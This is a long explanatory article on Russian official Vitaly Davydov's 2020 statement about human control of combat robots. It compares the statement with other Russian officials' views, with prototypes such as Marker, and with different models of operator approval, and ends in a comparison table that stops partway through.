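# Vitaly Davydov on human control of lethal decisions by Russian combat robots

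## Who is Vitaly Davydov, and what did his foundation do with combat robots?

Vitaly Davydov is a Russian official who in 2020 was deputy general director of the Advanced Research Foundation, a state fund that pays for high-risk military research. Its projects include uncrewed military vehicles and vessels, which Russians usually call combat robots whether a person steers them or they can act by themselves. Davydov drew attention outside Russia in April 2020, when he told the state news agency RIA Novosti that such machines would gradually replace soldiers but that people would still have to direct them. His remarks bear on how much of a decision to kill must rest with a person, which governments also debate at the United Nations.

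Davydov was the foundation's deputy director, according to *Robots Will Replace Soldiers In Combat, Says Russia* (Atherton, 2020), a Forbes article published nine days after the interview of 21 April 2020. *Advanced military technology in Russia* (Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues, 2021), which cites the same interview, adds that he headed the foundation's scientific and technical council. Neither source gives the dates he took up or left either post.

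Andrei Grigoriev was the foundation's first general director, and Oleg Martyanov headed its robotics centre, which opened in 2015 according to the trade site Army Recognition. Davydov ran neither the foundation nor its day-to-day robotics work. He was also not the only person to hold the title of deputy general director. Thomas (2021), in *Russian Robotics*, a study for the US Army, names Igor Denisov in that post in 2015.

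### The foundation

Russia modeled the foundation on DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Adamsky (2014), in *Defense Innovation in Russia*, traces the foundation to a September 2010 speech in which Dmitry Medvedev, then president, called for a body to explore risky military technologies and cited DARPA as an example. Russia set it up in October 2012, after lobbying by Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister who oversaw the arms industry. Grigoriev gave it a horizon of 15 to 20 years and said it would produce only demonstration prototypes.

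It was small next to its model. The foundation received 3.3 billion roubles (about $100 million) for 2014, when DARPA had roughly $2.8 billion. Whether that was a rise or a cut is unclear, because one newspaper reported both on the same day. Panin (2014), in *Weapons Research Agency Strives To Rival U.S. Counterpart*, had the budget going up from 2.3 billion roubles, while The Moscow Times' *Military Research Foundation to Receive $100M in 2014* (2014) had a spokesman describing a decrease of 12.5 percent, which would put the 2013 figure near 3.8 billion. For 2021, Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, gives an estimate of $63 million. (In roubles that is probably more than in 2014, since the currency had lost over half its dollar value in between.)

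The foundation chooses projects from proposals sent in by companies and members of the public, and a board of trustees approves the programme. The board approved the first three-year plan, with eight projects, in August 2013. By January 2014 the foundation had chosen 12 main projects from 1,000 proposals and had a staff of 30, a third of the number planned. Bendett and colleagues report that by 2020 the defence ministry counted 40 projects under way, 15 of which had started in 2019.

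The first project the foundation announced from that plan gave the Kurchatov Institute, a state research centre, 170 million roubles to develop a "future soldier" who could operate a family of battlefield machines from a distance. In The Moscow Times' *Kurchatov Institute Developing Robot Soldiers*, a representative of the foundation described the aim as moving a person as far as possible from enemy fire and "giving him control of the robotic devices fighting for him". The design kept a human in charge, but its purpose was to protect him, and nothing in the description suggests a moral rule about who may fire.

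The foundation differs from DARPA in structure as well as money. DARPA belongs to the US defence department, while the foundation is outside the Russian defence ministry and ultimately answers to the president. Russian commentators whom Adamsky cites thought this would leave it short of administrative power. They also expected it to spend its time coordinating other people's research, since it would have no scientific base of its own. The ministry meanwhile announced a rival department for breakthrough technologies. Igor Korotchenko, editor of a Russian defence magazine, told Panin that the country lacked the specialists to spot promising fields and that most of the foundation's projects built on past research. Nadibaidze cites a similar, later Russian view that the foundation supports ideas developed elsewhere and, unlike DARPA, does not start projects itself.

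The foundation can show that a combat robot works, but it cannot decide that the army will have one. *Combat Robot “Marker” to be Completed in 2021* (New Defence Order. Strategy, 2020), which relays Russian state media, reports a 2020 interview with Davydov about Marker, the foundation's best-known robot. He said the foundation studies technologies and proves that weapons based on them are possible, and "relevant governmental customers" then decide whether to create specific models. For that reason, he said, it keeps in touch with the defence ministry, the industry ministry, the Federal Security Service, the emergencies ministry and the National Guard. Davydov therefore talks about how robots will fight as a funder of prototypes, while other people choose what the army buys and write its rules for opening fire.

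### Kinds of human control

Nadibaidze places weapons on a spectrum from remote control to full autonomy, based on how much they leave to a person. Under remote control, a person steers the machine and fires its weapon from a distance. An unarmed bomb-disposal robot with a camera and a cable works on the same principle.

Autonomous weapons involve the least human control. Once switched on, they can select and attack targets without further human action. The usual example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area and dives onto a target). A March 2021 UN report suggested that it had attacked autonomously during the Libyan civil war, but it remains unclear whether it was operating that way.

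"Human control" is a looser phrase than either of these, and it covers at least three arrangements.

When each attack needs approval, the machine may find a target but cannot fire until a person agrees. Thomas describes a Russian system of this kind, Unikum, which can run ten robots at once, assign them roles, send them to good positions and search for targets. An operator remains responsible for attacking the targets they find.

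Under supervision with a veto, the machine may fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, some naval guns defend ships by firing automatically at incoming missiles, and an officer can stop them.

Task-setting requires the least human involvement during the attack. A person sets the mission, the area and the kinds of target beforehand, and the machine then finds and attacks targets on its own, as when a crew launches a loitering munition over a district to strike any radar it detects there.

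A weapon under human supervision with a veto, or under task-setting, still meets the definition of an autonomous weapon because it needs no further human action before it fires. A person decides on each attack only when they must approve it or when they operate the weapon by remote control. An official can therefore promise human control in good faith and still allow a wide range of autonomous weapons.

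A combat robot may find its own way across a forest while an operator still decides every shot. Readers can therefore learn little about who controlled the gun from a report that a robot "acted autonomously" unless the report also specifies which task the robot performed.

### Nerekhta, FEDOR and Marker

Nerekhta, the most conventional of the foundation's robots, was a small tracked vehicle developed with the Degtyarev arms plant. Interfax's *Combat robot Nerekhta confirms characteristics in military tests* (2019) lists combat, artillery reconnaissance and transport modules. The combat module carried a 12.7 mm or 7.62 mm machine gun, with an automatic grenade launcher as an extra, and the makers were considering anti-tank missiles. An operator fired the machine gun by remote control. Thomas, citing Russian military authors writing in 2019, adds that only a human could then decide to open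 fire with such robots.

The army tested Nerekhta in winter conditions in December 2017 to work out where a combat robot might fit among ground units, and a colonel in charge of military research told Interfax that the army would adopt it. In the Zapad-2021 exercise, it provided reconnaissance and fire support in a scripted drill. Bendett (2024), in *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War*, a survey of uncrewed ground vehicles up to May 2024, found no sign that Russia had deployed or tested Nerekhta in Ukraine. The larger combat robots of its generation were also absent. Bendett's explanation is that the military had built very few of these robots, tested them mostly outside combat, and kept their operators fairly close by, which reduces the benefit of using a robot.

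FEDOR, by contrast, was a humanoid robot 182 cm tall that copied the movements of a remote operator and could do some things by itself. The Russian company Android Technics built it, at first as a rescue robot for the emergencies ministry. In April 2017 a video of FEDOR firing guns caused alarm abroad. Rogozin insisted that Russia was not creating a Terminator, but a parts supplier broke off relations with the project. In its best-known assignment, a civilian one, FEDOR flew to the International Space Station in August 2019 and joined some cable connectors in weightlessness. After it returned in September, its developer's executive director said that it could not replace astronauts on spacewalks. We can learn very little from FEDOR about how Russia would control an armed robot in battle.

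Marker matters more because the foundation used it to test autonomy on a vehicle that could carry serious weapons. Android Technics began work on it in March 2018 and built five platforms, two tracked and three wheeled, each weighing about three tonnes, according to the trade site Army Technology. Davydov said its payloads included small arms, a machine gun, grenade launchers, drones and loitering munitions; other accounts add anti-tank missiles. Popular Science's *Russia’s Marker robot is a testbed for its next-gen military tech* describes it as a testbed for sensors, communications and group behaviour that later combat robots would use. Despite its weapons, the foundation did not intend to send Marker itself to war.

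The degree of human control over Marker varied between tests. In a 2019 demonstration, its turret followed the rifle scope of an infantryman, which suggests that a human could aim the weapon from elsewhere. Army Recognition reported that engineers first controlled the robot from an electronic tablet and were trying voice commands in 2020. Marker's driving became much more independent. Defence Blog's *Russia unveils new modular unmanned ground vehicle* describes a control system that plotted a route and changed it when the robot encountered trees or ravines. In 2021, Marker patrolled the Vostochny spaceport in both remote-controlled and autonomous modes, and that December four of the vehicles travelled together along a designated route in the Chelyabinsk region.

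The evidence about shooting is weaker. Army Technology states that in trials in August 2019 Marker "successfully tracked targets autonomously" and hit them, and that its combat version can compare what it sees with a stored catalogue of target images. Neither claim shows who gave the order to fire, since tracking and recognition are just as useful in a robot that waits for approval.

Android Technics declared the work complete in January 2022. Martyanov had said in 2020 that Marker would go to the defence ministry after its final tests, but Rogozin took it towards the front. By then he had lost his last state post, as head of the space agency, and was leading a volunteer group called the Tsar's Wolves. Only five Markers existed, and he announced that four were going to the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine (Hauptman, 2023, *Russia Says It Will Fast-Track Testing of Tank-Killing Robot in Ukraine*).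 They arrived in February 2023.

Rogozin publicly claimed far more for Marker than the tests had shown. Army Recognition reported the claim that it would "autonomously select a target" by importance and hit it with suitable firepower. If no operator had to confirm the shot, that would make Marker an autonomous weapon. Samuel Bendett doubted the claim. Writing for the Modern War Institute (2023), he said it was unclear whether the trial would use remote control, an operator who made the final decision on each target, or a robot that picked its own targets but left the final say to the operator. Bendett calls the last option "human on the loop", a phrase others use for a veto, but his description is closer to approval of each attack. In Popular Science's *Russia’s robot tanklet is being pitched as an anti-armor tool* (2023), he thought remote control was likely, to avoid losing the machines.

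No public result followed. In August 2023, *Российский боевой робот "Маркер" научили стрелять точнее и быстрее человека* (Петрова, 2023), a short item in the Russian magazine Profil, reported that Marker had shot faster and more accurately than humans, but in tests, not in combat. Later that year, state media said future versions would incorporate lessons from the war. By May 2024 Bendett could find no further news of Marker, even in the pro-Russian channels that had advertised its arrival. He suspected that such a large vehicle would have been an easy target for the small attack drones that by then covered the front.

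Ground robots did reach Russian troops. In October 2026 the government newspaper Российская газета ran *Железные пехотинцы* (2026) ("Iron Infantrymen"), a feature on their path from the first drawings to the front line. The robots Bendett had seen there two years earlier drew little on the foundation's showpieces. They were small, cheap machines that hauled supplies, laid mines or brought back the wounded. Volunteers had built many of them, and the supply and evacuation models he described were remotely controlled.

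## What did Davydov say about human control, and how firm was it?

Davydov's only known statement on human control dates from April 2020, when he told RIA Novosti that people would always have to set combat robots' tasks and control their actions. This rules out robots that choose their own missions, but not robots that fire without human approval. In 2014 he described undersea robots that could destroy an enemy and did not mention any human decision.

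### Undersea robots, October 2014

Davydov made the 2014 remarks to the military news service Interfax-AVN, which published them on 21 October. Interfax's *Combat robots to protect Russian oil and gas infrastructure in Arctic* (2014) lists him as deputy general director and chairman of the scientific and technological board, so he held both posts by then.

Davydov expected undersea combat robots to protect Russian oil rigs and transport networks in the Arctic at some point. He said the foundation was working on robots and "autonomous gadgets" that could guard infrastructure and control the waters. Their duties would include "detecting, tracking and, if necessary, destroying a potential enemy". The machines might sit on the sea bed or travel on special submersibles.

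The report mentions no requirement for human approval. Davydov did not specify whether an officer on shore or the robot itself would judge when destruction was "necessary". It would be a mistake to read much into this, because he was talking mainly about oil and gas, and he told Interfax that the foundation was so far concentrating more on mineral development than on defence. "Autonomous" may also have meant only that the machines would navigate without a pilot.

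Two other sets of remarks from those years are easy to mistake for his. A representative of the foundation, whom The Moscow Times did not name, made the 2013 promise to give a soldier control of the robots fighting for him. The other remarks came from Sergei Garbuk and Igor Denisov, whom reports from 2015 also describe as deputy heads of the foundation. No statement by Davydov from 2013 to 2017 on who decides to use lethal force is available, so his view can be dated only to April 2020. The Russian text of his 2020 condition is also unavailable.

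### The RIA Novosti interview, April 2020

RIA Novosti published the interview on 21 April 2020 under a headline that Nadibaidze translates as "The ARF [Advanced Research Foundation] Assessed the Prospects of Replacing Living Soldiers with Combat Robots". In it, Davydov made a conditional forecast and gave a reason for it.

Davydov forecast that living fighters would "gradually begin to be replaced by their robotic 'brothers'". He thought robots could act "faster, more accurately and more selectively than people". Six weeks later, in a talk at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Samuel Bendett quoted him as calling the use of such machines inevitable if "we do not want people to die on the battlefield". The quotation appears in CNAS's transcript, *Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI* (2020).

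Davydov's condition, as Nadibaidze reported it in January 2022, 21 months after the interview, was that human control was "always required in order to set the machine's tasks and control their actions". This is her English paraphrase, not a quotation, so "always" may be her word or his. Everything that follows about how much control he wanted depends on this one paraphrase.

On the same day, Davydov also discussed arming Marker. The Russian state outlet Sputnik carried his remarks, and Global Times' *Russian Military Robot to Be Armed With Kamikaze Drones* (2020) reprinted them. He said the robot would carry drones for "both reconnaissance and destruction of enemy targets", and that the drones would destroy the targets by hitting them. The question of human control is especially pressing for such drones, because a person who wants to approve the attack has to do so before the drone dives.

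The forecast is hard to test because it has no date. In April 2026, RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* described ground robots as a quieter part of the war than aerial drones but an increasingly important one, and advised readers not to worry about real-life Terminators yet. In Russia, replacing infantry was still a prediction that November, when the arms maker Vladislav Lobaev told the news agency TASS that androids and robot dogs could take over in the coming years, Lenta.ru reported.

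### The condition in English-language reports

Most English-speaking readers saw Davydov's forecast without his condition that people set the tasks. CNAS's summary of Atherton's Forbes article quotes the line about robotic "brothers" and describes replacing soldiers as "a matter of when, not if" for Russia, but omits the condition.

The Middle Eastern news site Al Bawaba picked up the story from Forbes on 3 May. Its article, *Will Russia Replace Human Soldiers With Robots?* (2020), repeats the forecast but leaves out the condition. It also relays Forbes's own concern about "handing over the decision to kill to an autonomous machine". Readers would have thought that human control was a concern of American journalists, because nothing in the article showed that Davydov had accepted any need for it.

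The entertainment site Syfy Wire changed the story most. In *Will Russia deploy squads of robotic soldiers on the battlefield by 2025?*, Spry called Davydov's machines "autonomous robo-soldiers" and wrote of Russian plans for "self-aware weapons". Davydov's quoted words contain neither idea and do not mention 2025. The year may come from a 2014 defence ministry programme that, according to Nadibaidze, aimed to make 30 percent of Russia's combat power at least partly robotic by 2025.

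Even Bendett, who reads the Russian press closely, gave the reason and the forecast but not the condition in his CNAS talk. When a listener asked about human control, he gave the Russian military's position and did not cite Davydov.

These omissions made Davydov sound more willing to let robots decide whether to kill than he was. How much they exaggerated his willingness depends on what the condition requires.

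### What the condition requires

If a person only gives the robot its orders and has no part after that, the first half of Davydov's condition is still met. Had he stated only that half, his promise of human control would have been compatible with almost any autonomous weapon, because everyone who proposes such weapons expects people to decide which wars to use them in.

The requirement that people "control their actions" adds something, but it is hard to tell how much. Read strictly, it would require a person to approve every shot, since firing is an action. But steering around a tree is also an action, and the foundation was building Marker so that nobody would have to control that. Davydov therefore cannot have meant every action, and the paraphrase gives no reason to assume that he reserved firing for people.

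Supervision with a veto is the more natural reading, and the Russian language gives it some support. Translators use the English word "control" for both *upravlyat'*, which means to steer or run something, and *kontrolirovat'*, which usually means to check or monitor it. If Davydov used *kontrolirovat'*, he may have been asking for less than an English reader would assume.

Nadibaidze describes a Russian experiment in which a drone found a target and sent the coordinates to a ground vehicle, which would then decide whether to attack. A human operator could observe everything through the robots' cameras. If the operator had also set the task, the experiment would arguably have met both parts of Davydov's condition, even though the vehicle made the decision to attack. Nadibaidze does not mention whether the operator could have stopped the vehicle.

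The word "task" is just as elastic. Bendett told CNAS that Marker's operator should eventually need to give "only target designation", after which the robot would choose its route and its weapon. If a task is "destroy that vehicle", then the person who sets it has already chosen the target, and the control is at least as tight as approval of each attack. If the task is "hold this district", the person has chosen no target at all. (Bendett also said the plan was for Marker to become a fully autonomous weapon, so target designation was probably not meant as a permanent limit.)

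An essay from the Hoover Institution goes further. It predicts that humans, being slower, will leave the battlefield and write the algorithms by which robots operate. They would remain in "ultimate control" but make no operational decisions during the fighting. One could stretch Davydov's words to cover even this arrangement by counting the algorithm as both the task and the control, but "control their actions" suggests a person who is present in some way while the robot acts.

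At most, the paraphrase implies that humans set the task and keep some oversight during the mission. It is also unclear whether Davydov was stating a rule. "Required" could mean that people ought to keep control, or that robots cannot yet manage without them. If he meant only that the technology was immature, he would have good reason to drop the condition when it improved.

### One operator and five robots

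An example with invented numbers shows how different these readings are in practice. Suppose one operator is in charge of five robots, and each robot has found four possible targets, for a total of twenty, all visible from the start. The operator needs ten seconds for each decision, and the robots need no time of their own.

If the operator must approve each attack, he makes twenty decisions, which take 200 seconds in total. A target waits 105 seconds on average, and the last one waits the full 200 seconds. Faster robots would not shorten these waits, because the robots already spend the whole time waiting for his approval.

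Now suppose each robot announces a target, waits ten seconds, and fires unless the operator stops it. The five robots get through their twenty targets in four rounds, or 40 seconds. The operator has time to examine only one target per round, or four in all, so the robots attack the other sixteen without anyone examining them.

Under task-setting, the operator makes one decision before the attack and none about any particular target. That decision takes ten seconds if a single order covers all five robots, though planning a real mission takes much longer.

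| Arrangement | Human decisions | Operator's time | Targets a person can judge before the robot fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each attack | 20 | 200 seconds | 20 of 20 |
| Supervision with a veto, ten-second pause | up to 4 | 40 seconds | up to 4 of 20 |
| Task-setting | 1 | 10 seconds, beforehand | 0 of 20 |

Davydov's condition is compatible with every row of the table, even though the number of targets a person judges ranges from twenty to zero.

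A longer pause would make the veto more useful. The operator needs 50 seconds to examine all five targets in a round, so four rounds take 200 seconds, as long as approving each attack. A veto saves time only by leaving some targets unexamined. Even with the longer pause, if the operator fainted or looked away, a robot under a veto would shoot, while one that needs approval would hold its fire.

Five operators, one for each robot, could approve all twenty attacks in 40 seconds. None of them would have to be near the fighting, so this arrangement would save soldiers' lives just as well. But it would not save manpower, which Russia also wants to do. Bendett told CNAS that the defence ministry always cites demographic problems, along with the country's size and very long border, when explaining why it needs such machines. Marcinek and Han (2023), in *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century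 Strategic Competition*, also expected Russia to rebuild its forces under tighter financial limits after the invasion of Ukraine. A state in that position has good reason to give each operator as many robots as possible, which also makes approval of each attack slow.

### Speed and approval

Davydov's argument for robots is hard to reconcile with requiring human approval. If their advantage is that they act faster than people, waiting for each confirmation reduces that advantage. His claim that they are more selective raises a deeper problem. If a robot is better than a person at telling a soldier from a farmer, the person checking its choices is the worse judge, and it is not obvious why that person should have the final say.

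A robot can keep much of its speed, without losing accuracy, while a person makes the decision to fire. It can search, recognise targets, move into position and aim at machine speed, then leave the person with a single yes or no. Bendett described Russian thinking about AI in aircraft and tanks to CNAS in these terms, saying that the software analyses the situation and offers the best option "so that the human in the end can push the red button".

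On selectivity, an operator who judges targets less accurately than the robot can still be a useful check if he makes different mistakes. Suppose, in another invented case, that a robot picks 1,000 targets and 50 of them are civilians. The operator notices half of these errors but also wrongly refuses a tenth of the 950 legitimate targets. He makes 120 errors to the robot's 50, but he reduces the number of civilians attacked from 50 to 25 while refusing 95 legitimate targets. Keeping him is therefore better if killing a civilian is much worse than missing a legitimate target.

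The robots' selectivity was more a hope than a finding. Bendett told Forbes, in remarks that Spry quotes, that when Russian officials say robots save soldiers from danger, they are assuming that an advanced machine will "eventually" be able to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. Until it can, the case for a human check is stronger than my invented figures suggest.

The reply works less well when there are only seconds to act, as with an incoming missile or a swarm of drones. Fortune (2023) reported that fully autonomous drones were already defending Ukrainian energy facilities against other drones. The targets there are machines, so it is easier to forgo human approval. Davydov's wording allows for such an exception, but he did not make one.

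Davydov wanted robots mainly so that people would not die on the battlefield, but that reason does not determine how much control people should keep. A remotely controlled robot already takes the soldier out of the line of fire, and Fortune noted that supporters of fully autonomous weapons also argue that they keep soldiers out of harm's way. Only the claims about speed, accuracy and selectivity favour giving the robot more of the decision, and most English-language reports repeated those claims.

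### What he left out

Davydov gave no reason why people must keep control, at least in any English account of the interview. The reason determines how long the requirement for human control lasts. If people must stay in charge because robots make mistakes, their role should shrink as the robots improve, but improvement would make no difference if the reason is that somebody has to answer for a death.

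Davydov did not cite a law, a military regulation or a technical standard. He also did not specify who the controlling person would be, so it could be a soldier watching a video feed or a commander who signed an order the day before. Even if he had proposed a rule, he could not have bound the army to it, because the foundation only builds prototypes and other bodies decide what the army adopts.

The most serious gap concerns the radio link, which an enemy can jam to cut the robot off from its operator. A robot that needs approval for each attack then cannot fire, while one under task-setting carries on as before. For a robot supervised with a veto, the designers have to choose in advance whether it treats silence from the operator as "stop" or "go ahead". If they choose "go ahead", the operator cannot veto an attack while the signal is jammed.

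The undersea robots Davydov described in 2014 would face this problem even without jamming. Radio waves travel very poorly through sea water, and sound carries little information over long distances, so a robot on the Arctic sea bed could not count on reaching an operator unless it had a cable. The condition he set in 2020 would be harder to meet for these robots than for any other machine he is known to have described.

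## Did other Russian officials and developers say the same?

Davydov's position was close to what most other Russian officials and military authors said. Between 2014 and 2021, those who described existing combat robots nearly always said that a person controlled the weapon. They disagreed about future robots, and some wanted machines that would choose and attack targets by themselves. In 2021 the defence minister announced that Russia was already producing robots that could fight alone.

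*Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett et al., 2021), a broad survey of Russian-language sources published a year after Davydov's interview, supports this reading. It found a widespread view that an operator should stay in the decision cycle to avoid unintended military and ethical consequences. It also found that some Russians considered total autonomy inevitable in future wars, partly because of how they interpreted American intentions.

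### A person in charge

In June 2015 Andrei Grigoriev, then head of the foundation, told RIA Novosti that its humanoid robot would learn to run by the end of the year, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Terminator-Style Killer Robot to Learn to Run* (2015). A person would control the robot remotely from a safe place. Grigoriev said it was meant for work "in extremely dangerous conditions". These remarks explained how one prototype worked and did not address who should decide to kill.

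Grigoriev's interview with the same agency in July 2016 comes closest to Davydov's forecast. RT's *War machine* (2016) quotes him as saying that future war would "involve operators and machines, not soldiers shooting at each other", with the soldier gradually turning into an operator. Both men predicted that soldiers would be replaced gradually and that people would keep a role, but Grigoriev's "operator" is as vague as Davydov's "control". Grigoriev also wanted to build the robots into large reconnaissance-strike systems, which connect sensors to weapons so that forces can hit a target soon after finding it.

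Harrison and Bobyak (2016), in *Defense Technology Monitor*, took the interview as a sign that Russian research would eventually make traditional soldiers obsolete. Grigoriev had added that people would still have a role on the battlefield until robotic warfare became a reality.

In August 2014 defence ministry spokesman Dmitry Andreyev also said that a robot the ministry was testing to guard missile silos was a "remote-controlled firing system", according to The Moscow Times' *Battle Robots to Guard Russian Missile Silos by 2020* (2014). He described remote control even though a closed military site is one of the easier places to let a robot fire by itself, because few civilians have any reason to be there. Vladimir Putin had made a more general statement in 2006, when he said that the use of battle robots "is impossible without human agency", according to Eremenko's *Russia Wants In on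 a Killer Robot Future* (2014).

Dmitry Rogozin, then a deputy prime minister, told students and scientists in Tomsk in October 2016 that he was afraid "man might give up the right to strike back to a machine", according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Deputy Prime Minister Rogozin Fears Robot-Launched Nuclear Strike* (2016). He was talking about nuclear retaliation, where a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Nadibaidze links Russian distrust of machines in important decisions to the memory of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a satellite warning of an attack to be false.

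Rogozin did not fear robots in general. Apparently at the same meeting, he said Russia had too few people to defend its territory and was moving towards intelligent weapons "because we need them", according to TASS's *Russia stakes on intelligent weapons*. Someone can consistently want a person to control nuclear weapons and a robot to guard the border, so his warning offers little support for human control of the kind of machines Davydov discussed.

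In a 2019 article in the journal of Russia's Academy of Military Science, the military authors P. A. Dul'nev and V. V. Korablin treated the choice of when to open fire as a problem still to be solved. In Thomas's summary, that decision was "currently" trusted only to a human using remote control. The word "currently" limits this description to the technology and practice of 2019, so it is not a promise about later robots.

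Dul'nev wrote that only people decide to fire, but his other work from that year suggests that he expected this to change. With three different co-authors, he described a future class of "intelligent" robots that could organise their own actions in real combat. Thomas reports that people would then exercise "passive control" and perhaps make some decisions about the conduct of operations.

### Machines that decide

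Rogozin had sounded much keener on autonomy in March 2014. He told the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta that Russian projects included a combat system capable of "delivering strikes on its own", though Eremenko notes that Rogozin did not elaborate. On the same occasion he mentioned an android that would drive and shoot under remote control, so he was evidently willing to develop both kinds of machine at once.

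In February 2016, Pavel Popov, a deputy defence minister, promised robots "able to act independently on the battlefield", according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Army to Introduce New 'Robot Warriors'* (2016). He said a single control system would run the special robot units but did not specify who would fire. The military expert Viktor Murakhovsky said robotics could not make a serious leap forward until somebody had developed artificial intelligence.

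The foundation was already working on that in 2015, when Sergei Garbuk, one of its deputy heads, announced research towards a "man-made operator" that would replace people in solving problems that demand intelligence. He expected results in seven to ten years. RUSSOFT's *Russia hopes to create robots with artificial intelligence within 7-to-10 years* (2015) quotes him as saying that it could "control combat engineering", while Sputnik's *He'll Be Back* (2015) has "run military hardware". Sputnik's wording makes more sense, and the Russian word *tekhnika* can mean either engineering or equipment.

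Garbuk's team expected to list 30 to 40 tasks that people did better than machines, including recognising faces and making decisions in unpredictable circumstances. Garbuk did not mention opening fire. A year later, his superior, Grigoriev, placed the operator at the centre of future war, a role that would disappear if software replaced the operator. Garbuk also dismissed the idea of computers taking over the world as unscientific, and complained to Sputnik that doomsday films were holding back technical progress.

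Arms makers went further. In July 2017 Sofiya Ivanova, a spokeswoman for Kalashnikov, told TASS that the company was building a "fully automated combat module" that used neural networks to identify targets and could shoot at them, according to Defense One's *Russian Weapons Maker To Build AI-Directed Guns* (2017). Kalashnikov had a product to sell, so her statement is better evidence of what the company thought buyers wanted than of what the module could do.

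Scientists at the defence ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute made the clearest proposal to let robots fire. In a 2018 article, they recommended decision-making systems for "autonomous movement and use of equipment according to its purpose, including weapons". Interfax's *Russian combat robots may be allowed to use weapons independently* brought the article to wider notice in February 2019.

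But the institute was recommending research and had no power to authorise robots to fire. It also wanted the military to develop methods for analysing a scene and identifying targets. A robot would need these before anyone could sensibly trust it with a weapon, and the recommendation suggests that they were not yet good enough.

Nadibaidze reports that defence ministry officials and military experts also commonly argue that AI will reduce the moral and psychological burden on soldiers. This argument favours autonomy more than Davydov's wish to save soldiers' lives does, because a remote operator still has to decide whether to kill someone, and only a machine that makes the decision would relieve him of that burden.

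### Shoigu's robots

Sergei Shoigu, the defence minister, made the boldest claim. On 21 May 2021 he said that Russia had begun serial production of combat robots, which were no longer just experimental. He said they belonged in science-fiction films because they were "able to fight autonomously", in the words of Yeni Şafak's *Russia launches mass production of combat robots* (2021). The Georgian business site bm.ge relays TASS's English version, "capable of fighting on their own", so the claim does not depend on one translation.

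Shoigu had described something different three years earlier. At a forum in March 2018, an audience member asked him whether soldiers might soon become pilots and coordinators of remote-controlled equipment. He replied that this was "already a reality", according to Interfax's *Shoigu announces plans to begin serial production of combat robots in 2018* (2018). In *What Moscow Thinks About When It Thinks About War Robots*, Bendett (2018) took him to mean machines that humans operate remotely.

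Events around the 2021 speech make it doubtful that the army was about to receive robots that chose their own targets. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Moscow Forming First Robotic Military Units* reported that, a month before the speech, Shoigu had confirmed plans for Russia's first robotic unit, which would have a control point for every four robots. Its robots would include the Uran-9, a small uncrewed tank that can run by remote control or autonomously. In October 2021 the commander of the land forces announced that trial operation of the Uran-9 would begin in 2022, although the machine was supposedly already past the experimental stage. In January 2022, Nadibaidze still described the robots in use as remotely operated.

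Shoigu was giving a lecture at a public educational event and did not name the robots. "Fighting on their own" may have meant that they could drive and track targets without help. As defence minister, he was willing to advertise autonomy to the public, but his words are weak evidence that the robots had no human operator.

### Autonomy on conditions

Igor Denisov, another deputy head of the foundation, said in a radio interview in October 2015 that the ideal robot is a totally autonomous system that thinks and solves tasks like a person. According to Thomas, Denisov found it hard to describe any military system that way at the time, because existing robots worked under human control. Denisov gave no reason to keep the operator once such a robot became possible.

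Sergei Abramov, an industrial director at the state arms corporation Rostec, told TASS in February 2019 that many of the weapons Rostec was developing could decide which target to select. Nadibaidze quotes him as calling this "a serious decision" and saying that much therefore still depended on the operator. Abramov said a person must be "100% certain that the target is right" before switching a robot to fully autonomous mode.

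As with Davydov's "task", the strictness of Abramov's condition depends on whether the operator has already chosen the target. An operator cannot be certain of a target that nobody has found yet, so the condition, taken literally, forbids sending a robot to search for targets and attack them by itself. That would make it stricter than Davydov's, although "100%" was probably a figure of speech.

### Military writing in 2025 and 2026

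The war in Ukraine has given Russian authors a practical reason to reduce the operator's role. Burenok (2025), in *Battlefield Robotization*, argues that the cycle of finding a target, giving orders and checking the result has shrunk to minutes or even seconds, and that people now slow it down. He wants fewer people on the battlefield and fewer controlling robots, with AI taking over as much as possible of the work of analysis and preparing decisions.

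Someone still has to make a decision after it has been prepared. Burenok expects near-future assault units to consist of remotely controlled robots, and he admits that nobody has yet used coordinated groups of robots for real combat tasks in unpredictable conditions.

Breshenkov and Nechayev (2025) go further in *Prospects for the application of robotic complexes (systems) with artificial intelligence*, where they expect autonomous control systems to let robots choose targets themselves and destroy them accurately. They work at the research centre of the National Guard, Russia's internal security force, which also uses attack drones in Ukraine. More independence in tasks such as finding and identifying targets would also make robots harder to stop by jamming their radio links, a problem that Davydov's condition did not address.

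They are less comfortable about the law. According to them, existing rules do not provide for a robot's independent decision to strike, yet practice in Ukraine has run well ahead of the rules. They also complain that no legal act settles who may decide on a drone's combat task or who answers for the result, and they want legislation to name the responsible people. This is a striking admission from a state research centre, but the article describes no case in which a robot chose and attacked a person. (Their statement that no country has regulated such systems is too sweeping, because the US Defense Department has had a directive on autonomy in weapons since 2012.)

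Other recent work gives AI a smaller role or keeps the operator but extends his reach. In *The Digital War Is the New Reality* (2025), Yuri Baluyevsky, a former chief of the General Staff, and the defence analyst Ruslan Pukhov expect AI to be important but secondary for a long time. They give more weight to cheap, small components and better networks. *Роботизация поля боя* ("Robotisation of the Battlefield"), a slide presentation dated 19 March 2026 on the site csr-nw.ru, describes one operator coordinating machines across hundreds of kilometres. It predicts exponential growth in the reach of operations once forces overcome the limit on "objects per operator". An operator with that many machines could hardly approve each attack.

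Russian authors are therefore now more openly impatient with the human operator than Davydov was, but they have not agreed to remove him.

### Institution, date or audience?

| Date | Speaker | Machine described | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | Rogozin, deputy prime minister | In development | The machine, without details |
| 2015 | Garbuk, foundation | Future | Software replaces the operator; firing not mentioned |
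| June 2015 | Grigoriev, foundation | Prototype | A remote operator |
| October 2015 | Denisov, foundation | Existing and ideal | A person now, ideally the machine |
| July 2016 | Grigoriev, foundation | Future | An operator with an undefined role |
| 2018, reported 2019 | 3rd Central Research Institute | Future | The machine |
| 2019 | Dul'nev and Korablin, military authors | Existing | A person |
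| February 2019 | Abramov, Rostec | In development | The machine, once the operator is certain |
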